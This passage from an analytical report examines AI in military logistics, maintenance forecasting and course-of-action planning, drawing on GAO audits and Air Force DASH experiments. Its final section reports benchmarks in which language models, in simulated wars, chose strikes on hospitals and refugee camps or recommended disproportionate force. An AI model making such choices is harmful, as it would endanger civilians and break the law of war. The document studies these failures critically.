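The rate is the weak point, because most of an armed force's records come from peacetime. If the figure of 25 rounds comes from exercises and the guns fire 40 in battle, they will need 960 rounds in three days and the forecast will fall short by more than a third. This is another example of distribution shift, and it affects every unit at once. In peacetime, forecasting errors partly cancel out because one unit's surplus can cover another's shortage. When a war starts, consumption rises in every unit, and there is no surplus to share.

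War can also change the supply network itself. For 25 years the US Navy fuelled its ships in the Middle East from a hub of shore bases. Iranian attacks effectively shut the hub down, according to *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics* (Taylor, 2026). Military Sealift Command replaced it with commercial tankers that cycle in and out of the area and refuel other vessels at sea. A model fitted to the 25 years of records could still have estimated how much fuel a destroyer burns, but its estimates of delivery times would have been based on ports that the ships could no longer use.

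Even an unbiased forecast causes shortages if planners treat it as exact. If a unit has no reserve and receives only the average amount forecast, it will need more than it receives in roughly half of all delivery periods. How large a reserve it should hold depends on how much consumption varies around the average, and a single-number forecast leaves that information out.

### Allocation as an optimisation problem

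Once planners know the demand, they have to decide which depot supplies which unit. In mathematical form, let *x* be the number of truckloads that go from a given depot to a given unit, and let *c* be the cost of each of those trips in money or hours. The software looks for the set of *x* values that does the following:

minimise the sum of *c* × *x* over all pairs of depots and units

subject to three kinds of limit:

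- *Stock:* no depot sends out more than it holds.
- *Demand:* every unit receives at least what it needs.
- *Transport:* the trips do not require more trucks, drivers or road space than the force has.

Suppose two artillery batteries each need four truckloads of shells. The North depot has four truckloads and the South depot has six. The table gives the driving time for each trip.

| | From North depot (4 in stock) | From South depot (6 in stock) |
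|---|---|---|
| First battery (needs 4) | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Second battery (needs 4) | 5 hours | 3 hours |

The best plan supplies each battery from its nearer depot, which takes four two-hour trips and four three-hour trips, or 20 truck-hours in total. Anyone can find this plan by eye. But with hundreds of units, dozens of supply types and a limited number of trucks, there are far too many combinations to check by hand, and software does much better than a person.

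Its answer still depends on the stock figures. Suppose the North depot holds two truckloads instead of four. The best plan now takes 28 truck-hours, because two loads for the first battery have to make the six-hour trip from the South depot. Those loads also use up the South depot's reserve. If the staff discover the mistake only when trucks arrive at the North depot, they must find eight more truck-hours, probably by taking trucks from another task. Anyone who was counting on the South depot's spare shells must also plan again, even if their plan had no other errors.

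Software can both cause such cascades and help staff manage them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that computers are good at working out the consequences of a late change, which staff can do by hand only in simple cases. But if a stock figure is wrong, a program that recalculates every linked plan spreads the error to all of them within minutes. In the slower manual process, a clerk who knew the depot might have questioned the figure.

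Logistics AI can fail because its goal is wrong, even when its data is right. In 2017, seven analysts at the US Army's Logistics Support Activity were saving about $100 million a year by checking a tenth of all transport requests and moving freight from aircraft to cheaper transport. The Army hoped that IBM's Watson software, then still in a pilot project, could check every request, according to *Army logistics integrating new AI, cloud capabilities* (Stone, 2017). A program designed only to minimize freight costs would send almost nothing by air. It would not account for a tank standing idle for three weeks while its part crossed an ocean.

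Developers can add such costs, but they need a number for each one, and in a shortage those numbers determine which units go without. If total demand exceeds total stock, no plan satisfies all the limits. Developers usually handle this by allowing shortages and attaching a penalty to each, with higher penalties for the units that matter most. Mishra's Navy official said that items directly supporting flights and combat come first, and that the strike group's commander sets the priorities together with the regional command. In an optimisation model those priorities become weights. Commanders change their priorities during a battle, and if nobody updates the weights, the software will keep favouring the previous main effort.

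### Four steps to a delivery of shells

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's study of ammunition resupply for US Army artillery is the most detailed public account of how such software might fit into real staff work. They divide resupply into four steps and suggest what Maven could add to each.

Staff first forecast requirements from the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy's situation. Maven already holds the list of targets, including those that analysts are still developing, and updates it in real time. A forecast based on that list would reflect the coming battle as well as past consumption.

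Next, staff find out what the guns have left. Each firing unit sends a logistics status report, or LOGSTAT, on its fuel, ammunition and maintenance. It gives the stock on hand, the rate of use and the expected need over the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. An Army project called LOG TAK aims to replace them with digital reports that are faster to file and contain fewer mistakes.

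In the third step, officers check the incoming figures, ask what is available along the supply chain and write the order by hand. If Maven also held data on the location and readiness of depots and transport units, it could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send.

Finally, staff plan the deliveries. They need to know which trucks and roads are usable and where the enemy threatens them, and they must coordinate with the commanders whose areas the convoys will cross. Two Army engineering centres are developing tools to map these routes. Combined with the methods of parcel companies, such tools could produce a complete delivery plan in minutes instead of many hours, and staff could spend the time saved comparing alternatives.

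The system that the study describes does not exist, so the estimate of "minutes" comes from an analogy with companies such as UPS and FedEx. The analogy holds for the mathematics, which is the same for commercial packages and ammunition. It holds less well for delivery conditions because, as the study acknowledges, UPS does not deliver off-road or under fire.

The larger difference between UPS and an army is the data. UPS can run its scheduling software because it continuously collects data on its vehicles, warehouses and workers in one place. The US military has most of the equivalent information, but it is held separately by individual transport companies, depots and gun units, which often regard it as their own administrative paperwork. They worry that outsiders will misread the figures or find errors in them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these worries reasonable, but want the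 units to help connect the data instead of withholding it.

A major Pentagon review called for common data standards twenty years ago. Since then the services have made real progress in sharing intelligence and the positions of friendly units, but little in sharing data on ammunition stocks, spare parts or the availability of trucks and drivers. Even a very small gap can stop a plan. In one of the study's examples, from air planning, software finds two F-35 fighters that can carry the right missile and two pilots to fly them, but cannot determine whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile unless someone asks the squadron.

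This explains why the study ranks data above software as an obstacle. A contractor can write a scheduling program once, and working examples already exist, but someone has to count the shells every day, often while tired, under fire and busy with a more urgent task.

### A stock report that is 36 hours old

Late reports can do as much harm as false ones. Suppose the planner's screen shows 600 rounds for the battery that fires 200 a day. The planner expects them to last three days and schedules a delivery for day 2.5, with an apparent half day to spare. But the report is 36 hours old, and the battery has fired 300 rounds since then and has only 300 left.

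| | According to the screen | At the guns |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in stock now | 600 | 300 |
| Stock runs out | Day 3 | Day 1.5 |
| Delivery arrives | Day 2.5 | Day 2.5 |
| Result | Half a day to spare | One day without shells |

Every figure on the screen was correct when the unit sent it. The error follows from a simple relation:

time until empty = reported stock ÷ daily use − age of the report

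Each hour of delay in the report therefore takes an hour off the real supply, whatever the rate of fire. This plan had a 12-hour margin, so any report more than 12 hours old would have left the battery without ammunition for some time.

Software can correct for age by subtracting the estimated use since the report, which gives the right answer of 300 here. The correction requires a time attached to the report and a realistic rate of fire, which is hardest to get when the fighting intensifies. If the battery has actually been firing 300 rounds a day, it has only 150 left, which will last half a day, and it will then be without shells for two days until the planned delivery. That is longer than the two errors' separate effects added together, since a higher rate of fire with a fresh report would have left it without shells for half a day, and an old report at the expected rate for one day.

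Missing reports create a similar problem. A program that treats a blank as zero will send shells to a unit that may not need them. One that carries the last known figure forward will repeat the mistake in the table, using a report that gets older each day. Units in heavy fighting are likely to report late and to be short of ammunition, so the worst data may well come from the units that most need a delivery.

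### One route or two

Optimisation also tends to remove slack, meaning spare stock, time and transport, because slack uses resources and contributes nothing when all goes to plan. For example, suppose that each of two roads has an independent 20 percent chance of being cut. The planner can send the whole load along one road or half along each.

| | Whole load on one route | Half on each of two routes |
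|---|---|---|
| Everything arrives | 80% | 64% |
| Half arrives | 0% | 32% |
| Nothing arrives | 20% | 4% |
| Average share that arrives | 80% | 80% |

If two roads each carry an independent 20 percent risk of losing whatever is sent along them, splitting a load between them cuts the chance of losing everything from 20 percent to 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). It does not change the average amount that arrives, so a program that maximises average deliveries has no reason to split the load. A program that minimises driving time will fill the faster road before using the other. Planners who want to limit the risk of total loss have to write that goal into the model, for instance as a rule that no road may carry more than half of any unit's supply.

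Whether to split the load depends on how much the battery needs. If half a load is enough to keep it firing, splitting raises the chance of success from 80 to 96 percent. If it needs the full load for an attack the next morning, splitting lowers the chance from 80 to 64 percent. With enough trucks and shells, the planner could send a full load along each road. This would require twice the transport but give a 96 percent chance that at least one full load arrives. Peacetime auditors would probably consider the second convoy wasteful.

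The 4 percent figure also depends on the roads' risks being independent, much as the value of a second sensor does. Suppose both roads cross the same bridge, which has a 10 percent chance of being lost, and each road's total risk is still 20 percent. The chance that nothing arrives is then about 11 percent. Supply lines that look separate on a map can share a bridge, a fuel stop or an escort unit.

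### An enemy who can predict the plan

So far the 20 percent risk has been a fixed number, like the chance of bad weather, but the real risk can change because an enemy reacts. An efficient plan is also easy to predict. The same software with the same inputs will normally produce the same route, so an opponent with a good map and a rough idea of where the depots are can work out where the convoys will go.

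General Randall Reed, head of US Transportation Command, made this argument about the whole American supply system in September 2026. Industry built just-in-time delivery for a secure environment, and Reed called the result a "self-induced vulnerability", according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). He wants AI to help the command move to randomised routes and to "push" logistics, in which planners send supplies forward before units request them. Push logistics also depends less on timely stock reports, but more on forecasts.

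Choosing routes at random can make convoys harder to ambush. Suppose a convoy can take a four-hour road or a six-hour road, and the enemy has one ambush team. If convoys always take the shorter road, the team can wait there and catch every one. If the planner tosses a coin each time, the team catches half of them wherever it waits, and the average journey grows from four hours to five. With three usable roads, each equally likely to be chosen, the team would catch a third. An ordinary optimiser would always choose the shorter road to save the extra hour, because the benefit of randomising appears only when the model includes an opponent who learns. Randomising does little against an enemy whose drones can watch all the roads at once.

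Reed also warned that adversaries could use AI to manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". In the speech, the general gave no example of this happening and described randomised supply as an aim, without reporting any results. The obstacles Reed named were scarce data, flawed artificial data and the need for a lot of computing power. Scarce data is a particular problem for forecasting ambushes, because a force at peace has no recent record of them.

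### Transportation Command in the Iran war

The war that began on 28 February 2026 let Transportation Command try many of these ideas at once. Iran held up shipping near the Strait of Hormuz and struck American bases in the region. The command rerouted aircraft and cargo through other ports and airfields and spread its fuel over more storage sites. Reed told reporters that it never plans around "a single point of success", according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026). This is the two-route calculation on a much larger scale. The Vanguard USA, citing Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the command used AI agents to assess airfields when Spain blocked access early in the operation.

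The command built its 33 or so Maven applications by having its data scientists work alongside operators. The data scientists normally sat in a separate building and received requests by email. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that during the war they moved onto the floor of the operations centre for the first time, where they could follow the force's movements and the Iranian counter-attacks on the screens. Operators brought them problems, and the team had 24 hours to deliver a first working version, which it then revised as users commented.

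One tool gives Reed a summary of the previous day's movements each morning, including how many were late. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said it takes about 15 seconds to prepare a briefing that used to take a team of four or five people hours. Other tools filled gaps in the data on fuel and on the condition of aircraft and boats in the theatre, according to The Vanguard USA. The command's data also appears directly on the dashboard of Central Command's commander, who used to receive it in slides and emails.

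Almost all of this comes from Samuelson, who has an interest in the programme's success, and The Vanguard USA points out that DefenseScoop reported no independent check of the time savings. About half of the tools are still in use, which is somewhat better evidence because busy operators tend to abandon software that doesn't help them. But continued use doesn't show how often the summaries and forecasts were right. A forecasting tool put into use a day after it is requested cannot have a long record of testing, though the spreadsheets it replaces may not have had one either.

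Some tools fill in missing reports with estimates, which lets the rest of the software run and is often better than leaving a blank. These tools should be used with some caution, because a planner who cannot tell estimates from reports will trust both equally. In the battery example, an estimated 300 rounds calls for a different reserve than a counted 300.

### Predicting equipment failure

Armed forces can maintain a machine in three ways. *Reactive* maintenance repairs it after it breaks. *Preventive* maintenance replaces parts on a schedule, whatever their condition. *Predictive* maintenance uses sensor readings and past records to estimate when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it shortly before then.

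Sensors on a helicopter gearbox record data such as vibration and temperature during each flight. A model compares the readings with those from earlier gearboxes and estimates the chance of a failure within, say, the next 50 flying hours. Mechanics replace the gearbox if the chance exceeds a threshold. As with missile launchers, most alarms may be false because failures are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 gearboxes are about to fail, and the model flags nine of them along with 2 percent of the healthy ones. It will flag 29 gearboxes, of which about 20 are healthy.

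That can still be worthwhile, because removing 20 good gearboxes wastes money and labour, while missing a bad one can kill a crew. Precision too low for targeting can therefore be acceptable for maintenance. But the force needs 29 spare gearboxes to act on the whole forecast, and if it has only 10, mechanics have to choose which alarms to act on.

The best public record of military results is *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The audit found that the Pentagon adopted a policy of predictive maintenance in 2002 but that the services made little progress for most of the next twenty years. They had pilot projects on some aircraft, ships and vehicles, but did not regularly use forecasts to decide when to replace parts.

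Where they had tried it, the services reported some impressive results, which GAO's *Military Readiness* sets out in detail:

| Equipment | Result that the service reported |
|---|---|
| Marine Corps amphibious assault vehicles | Over 18 months, 32% less downtime, 69% fewer maintenance hours and 6% higher availability |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | An estimated 29 emergency landings avoided |
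| Navy F/A-18 fighters | About 80% fewer episodes of pilots suffering from lack of oxygen, pressure loss and similar problems |
| Army UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters | 16% lower spending on parts over six years |
| Air Force C-5 cargo aircraft | 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance avoided on eight aircraft in under two years |

The most persuasive case is a single Apache helicopter whose sensors detected a fault in the nose gearbox, which might have failed within a few hours of flight. An Army commander believed the warning may have saved the aircraft and its two crew members. Someone could examine the gearbox and confirm the fault. On a B-1 bomber, data analysis located a shorted wire that mechanics had failed to find.

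The totals are harder to interpret because an "avoided" landing or cost is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and the services made these estimates themselves. The Navy introduced its tool for the F/A-18 in 2019, after yearly episodes across several types of aircraft rose from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017. A number that high might have fallen without the tool once the Navy was looking for causes. Army aviation officials told GAO that they lacked the measures and historical data to show cause and effect. Some of the benefits are also small, such as the Air Force's 84 hours, which amount to roughly five or six per aircraft per year.

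GAO also found practical reasons for the slow adoption. Maintenance crews were short-staffed, and some complained that recording predictive work separately took time from urgent repairs. Parts were sometimes unavailable because supply rules were designed for ordering replacements after a part broke, so mechanics could not always act on a correct forecast.

GAO made 16 recommendations in its audit, and the services had carried out nine by January 2026. Each service now has an office in charge of predictive maintenance, and the Navy has set measures of its results and built a dashboard to track them. Six of the seven open recommendations are for the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force to set measurable goals and monitor their results too. The Army expects its first formal predictive maintenance programmes in fiscal year 2027. Three of the four services therefore still cannot show reliably how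 much their forecasts help, more than two decades after the policy began.

### The F-35's logistics software

The F-35 fighter shows what happens when a force makes its equipment dependent on such software from the start. The aircraft came with the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to manage maintenance, spare parts, training and mission planning. ALIS was mainly a record-keeping system with some prediction built in, so its history offers more evidence about data than about machine learning.

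GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) found that ALIS sometimes grounded aircraft that were ready to fly, because it relied on records with inaccurate or missing data. Staff at the five bases GAO visited agreed that some tasks had become faster, but the system still caused them serious problems. The Pentagon could not say how much these problems reduced the number of usable aircraft because it had not set up a way to measure them, although GAO had recommended doing so in 2014.

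The records also omitted real faults. In February 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report* described a finding by the Pentagon's test office about faults in the F-35's mission systems, some of which pilots must reset in flight. ALIS could not log these events automatically in the maintenance records, and pilots usually did not enter them by hand. Any model trained on those records would underestimate how often the systems fail, and more training on the same records would not correct the error.

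In 2020 the Pentagon began gradually replacing ALIS with a newer system, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). The test office, known as DOT&E, noted in an assessment of later F-35 tests that bases were receiving ODIN computers that still ran the ALIS software. In April 2026 the Pentagon gave GAO documents showing that it measures ODIN's performance, including how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks and how the system affects aircraft availability. GAO accepted this as meeting a recommendation it had made twelve years earlier.

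The share of time that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, while the fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The programme's own review found slow repairs, corrosion, limited factory capacity and too few spare parts. Air Force officials added that some new aircraft had arrived unfit for missions because their software was late. GAO does not blame the logistics software for the decline.

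Two of the causes, however, are failures of forecasting. For years the programme underestimated how many spare parts the fleet would need, and maintainers waited until parts ran out before ordering more instead of using the available data to predict when to order. Better prediction would have helped only partly. GAO had already warned in 2019 that the programme was not planning to buy enough parts, and some parts, such as the canopy, come from manufacturers that cannot make them fast enough. The recovery plan therefore combines better modelling of parts with about $7.3 billion for spares and repair materials through 2031, and aims to raise the share to 80 percent by 2030.

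## How good are the battle plans that AI generates?

Software can now propose courses of action to a military staff in seconds. In the best-known experiment, assessors judged 97 percent of one AI tool's plans viable, meaning that a force could carry them out and they made tactical sense. Only 48 percent of the plans that military crews wrote passed the same test. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the experiment favoured the software in several ways. In other tests, AI plans that read well have failed against a simulated enemy or broken the law of war.

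### How software produces a course of action

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes the four parts of planning in military doctrine. The staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action and tests them in wargames, and then the commander chooses one. Planning software follows much the same steps. Suppose a commander wants to destroy one of the missile launchers from the earlier example before dawn, without flying over a nearby town.

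The software first needs this order translated into a goal and a list of constraints, such as the deadline, closed airspace, available aircraft and the range of each weapon. A language model can do much of the translation. The software can produce a plan that breaks any limit missing from the list.

The next step is to generate candidate plans. Optimisation software, like that used in supply planning, can search through combinations of routes, aircraft, weapons and timings. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the US Air Force's work on these tools, describing a bomber that can approach from several directions. Each approach has its own risks and needs its own refuelling, reconnaissance and protection from air defences. Optimisation software can combine only the options that someone has entered. A language model is more flexible but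 also more likely to plan a flight that is longer than the aircraft's fuel allows.

The software then checks the candidate plans. It can use simple rules to detect a plan that uses one aircraft in two places at the same time. It can also simulate a plan many times against a modelled enemy and count how often the plan succeeds.

Finally, the software ranks the plans that pass. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, use a simple score:

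score = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

Suppose a direct attack on the launcher rates 0.9 for effectiveness, 0.6 for cost and 0.5 for risk, while a longer route rates 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the longer route scores higher, by 0.22 to 0.17. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the direct attack scores higher, by 0.46 to 0.41, although neither plan has changed. Setting the weights, like setting the penalties in a supply model, means making part of the commander's decision in advance.

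### DASH-2: matching weapons to targets

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested such tools in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of short experiments in Las Vegas. Developers watch battle managers, the staff who direct air operations as they happen, and build tools for one step of their work. In DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, teams from six companies and one from the Air Force had two weeks to write the software.

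The tools were given an identified target and had to find the best available weapon system to destroy it, a narrower task than writing a battle plan. According to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, they answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies' tools each gave more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Henley also writes that the software was about as accurate as the crews, but gives no accuracy figure for the crews.

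Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, was more cautious. Claude told reporters that the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while a crew took about 16 minutes to produce three. That makes the software about 400 times as fast per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Claude's example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Such a plan doesn't look absurd, so a reviewer has to know the weapon to find the mistake.

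Both accounts can be true, since crews make mistakes too. Henley also reports that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, so one flaw seems to have caused more than two thirds of that tool's bad recommendations. Developers can easily repair such a flaw once somebody finds it, but until then it can spoil hundreds of options at once.

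### DASH-3: whole courses of action

The task was harder in DASH-3, held in September 2025. American, Canadian and British crews and seven software teams had to produce complete courses of action, including routes, timing, fuel and supporting forces. The problems ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft whose base had been hit, to obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

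| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon system to a target | Build a whole course of action |
| Crews | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, 48% viable |
| Software | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good foundation. Evidently, a plan can count as viable and still need a fair amount of work.

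The comparison is between the best tool and typical crews. The official report gives no scores for the other tools, and selecting the top scorer after grading somewhat overstates how good it is. If six tools each had a true viability rate of 90 percent, and assessors graded 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 96 percent by luck. Luck of that size cannot explain the 49-point gap, but the typical tool may have scored much lower than 97 percent.

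The crews also worked at a disadvantage, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most had trained for air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved space, cyber and the sea. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They used unclassified approximations of the classified networks they knew, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Crews and software received the same 20 or so pages of guidance and weapons data, but people tended to forget or misremember it under pressure.

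The winning tool's developers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for the software. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the guidance changed. DASH-3 is therefore good evidence about a staff that faces an unfamiliar problem with new data and little time, if someone has prepared the data. It is much weaker evidence about experienced planners working on a routine strike.

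The Air Force both ran the experiment and judged the plans. Its report omits who the assessors were, what criteria they used and whether they knew which plans came from software. Expert judgements of this kind vary a good deal. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four qualified military planners graded the same 190 points in AI-written planning documents and split two against two on 26 of them.

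Viability is also judged before anyone has fought, and DASH-3 had no live enemy. The simulation could not fully include weather either, so organisers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. The experiment may never have tested the kind of cloud problem that Claude described after DASH-2. Vidra and colleagues measured the effect of a cleverer opponent in 50 artificial scenarios. Their plans won 92 percent of simplified battles when the opponent made a single random response, but 82 percent when it used the strongest of eight random responses. The scenarios were too simple for these percentages to apply to real planning, but real plans should also do worse against a cleverer opponent.

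None of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use, Ohlund said, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for building an executable plan. Errors can accumulate across these steps. If each step were right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 67 percent of plans would be free of errors.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of the steps, using separate tools to recommend what to do about a target, match weapons to it and add the supporting forces. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team completed five or six tasks in the time that one had taken a week earlier. The data was still being analyzed, so Ohlund spoke only of "initial trends" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). A July experiment used more ambiguous problems and changed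 the rules of engagement while crews were working. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports no viability figures from it, so the 97 percent figure from 2025 remains the main published result.

### Thousands of plans to check

A commander needs one good plan, so generating many helps only if the staff can find the good ones. The table applies two validity rates to the 6,000 solutions that a DASH-2 tool produced in an hour. The 97 percent rate comes from a different task in DASH-3, so that column illustrates what better software would achieve.

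| | 70% valid | 97% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans among 6,000 | 1,800 | 180 |
| Bad plans among the 300 for one problem | 90 | 9 |
| Time to check all 6,000 at one minute each | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Chance that three randomly chosen plans include a bad one | 66% | 9% |

Better software removes nine tenths of the bad plans but saves no checking time, because the reviewer does not know in advance which 180 are bad. In practice, a staff would have the software rank the plans and would read only the top few, so the ranking has to be reliable.

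A shortlist is somewhat safer than a single plan if its plans fail for different reasons. If each plan has a 70 percent chance of being valid and faults are independent, the chance that all three plans in a shortlist are bad is 2.7 percent. But a tool that ignores cloud cover will ignore it in every plan. If the three plans always share their faults, the chance that all are bad is 30 percent, the same as for a single plan.

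Automated checks can reduce the number of plans that staff have to read. A check that rejected nine in ten bad plans and no good ones would cut the number of bad plans from 1,800 to 180. The staff would be left with 4,380 plans, about 4 percent of them bad.

### A planner that tests its own plans

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with checks of this kind, built mostly at Zhengzhou University in China. The system plans simulated air attacks on a defended command centre. One software agent proposes routes, a second estimates the success, losses and time for each, and a third writes a timed sequence of actions for the bombers and their escorts. A rule-based program then checks resources, timing and logic, and sends the details of any violation back to the third agent for repair.

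Plans that pass go into a simulator, which runs each one many times against an opponent that fights back. The system ranks them by how often they succeed, with deductions for losses, ammunition used and departures from the planned route.

The full planner had a success rate of 86 percent, compared with 72 percent for a single language model that wrote the plan in one step. The reported improvement of 19.4 percent is the relative increase. Average losses fell by 41.7 percent, from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33, and the attackers fired fewer missiles. They took about a second longer to destroy the target, apparently because they chose safer routes.

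The planner achieved these gains against the simplest of the simulated opponents. The researchers also trained a language model to predict where the attackers would fly and had it run the defence. Against this tougher opponent, IFPV's plans succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for plans by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 percent for plans by Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Testing against a weak opponent can hide a plan's flaws. In the easier of two settings, Gemini's plans succeeded every time when an untrained language model ran the defence, but only 48 percent of the time against the trained one.

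It is less clear how much the checking itself contributed, because Huang and colleagues did not test the planner without its rule-checker. They did remove the three planning agents one at a time, and success fell furthest, to 65 percent, without the agent that finds routes. A small comparison of seven plans suggests that simulation finds faults that reading misses. A language model that judged the plans as text ranked four of the seven differently from the simulator. One plan read well, but its aircraft flew into the defenders' fire. The language model ranked it fourth and the simulator ranked it sixth. Human experts agreed with the simulator more closely than the language model did, differing only on the order of the top two plans.

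The simulated setting is much easier than a real operation. The map is flat, a battle lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, and the planner starts with the position, weapons and ammunition of every unit on both sides. A real staff would start from a map containing the false detections and old stock reports described earlier. A simulation can also reveal only the faults that its designers have modelled, so a plan to use the infrared weapon under cloud would pass in a simulator without weather.

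### Typical faults

Broken constraints are the easiest faults for software to catch, as long as someone has written the rule. Claude blamed the errors in DASH-2 partly on the two-week schedule, which left developers too little time to build in every check.

Omissions are harder to detect because no sentence in the plan is wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested 20 language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on mission analysis, the step before planners develop courses of action. Each model received ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Experts set 1,257 requirements across the ten scenarios, and the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of them. On average, models included 58 percent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those a planner would have to infer.

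About six in ten of the missed points were omissions. One brief by Claude Opus 5 referred only to "willing regional partners", although it cited the same paragraph three times and that paragraph named seven partner governments. The citations were correct, but a staff officer could not have learned from the brief which embassies to call. More reasoning effort made little difference. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human planners for comparison, so human staff working under pressure might miss just as much.

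Invented facts seem to be less common than omissions. DASH-3's organisers saw none, in an experiment that gave the tools a fixed set of data. In *MA-Bench*, incorrect or unsupported content accounted for under 2 percent of the missed points. But the grader was another language model that never saw the source documents, so it could have overlooked an invented detail that no requirement mentioned.

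Models more often present a doubtful report as fact. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues listed specific mistakes, including some of this kind, and counted how often the models made them. In the part of the brief that sets out known facts, the models made 44 percent of the mistakes they could have made. An error at this stage can do a lot of damage. If a model treats a launcher's probable position as certain, every later course of action depends on that position.

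Many candidates may also amount to few real choices. If 300 plans send the same aircraft along nearly the same route at slightly different times, the commander has one option. Vidra and colleagues found that only about two in eight candidates from simple random generators were worth keeping, meaning that no other candidate matched or beat them on every measure. A language model might do better or worse. For the launcher, a staff would learn more from three different kinds of plan, such as an air strike, an artillery strike and continued surveillance, than from 300 variations on an air strike.

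A plan can also score well because the score leaves something out. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, compares this danger with the American practice of measuring progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts, and only 2 percent of American commanders considered them an effective measure of success. Morale, surprise and the enemy's will to fight are hard to put into a planning program. IFPV's score omits all three, as well as harm to civilians.

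### Would the plans be lawful?

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks on military targets if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three unmodified language models choose targets in a simulated air war. Six fictional countries, all run by the same model, each chose up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions included diplomacy and strikes on military bases, dual-use sites such as power stations, and plainly civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

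| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 |

Even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target less than 2 percent of the time, but with up to 252 choices per simulation (6 × 14 × 3), that was enough to produce at least one such strike in most of its simulations. Across the models, the average expected number of civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

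Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept. The menu included ready-made unlawful strikes, no lawyer or commander reviewed the choices, and no human players took the same test. Each casualty figure is an average of three past attacks. All three models are well behind those available in late 2026.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a lawful recommendation in 92 percent of the situations where a legal limit applied, and the other two leading commercial models scored 85 and 88.5 percent. Violations usually occurred because a model failed to identify the limit. The most common violation was disproportionate force, followed by attacks on protected sites. The models also planned less well in difficult surroundings, with Claude's score for tactical quality falling from 0.94 in open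 country to 0.80 in towns. Three of the tested models also served as judges, which may have inflated their own results. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and also found critical gaps.

Li and colleagues found that three small models that can run on a laptop did much worse, giving lawful recommendations only 31 to 39 percent of the time. Compressing the models to run faster lowered these rates further, in one case from 31 to 7.5 percent. A headquarters with a good connection can use the large models, but a unit that has lost its connection may have only a small model.

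## How much faster do military decisions become?

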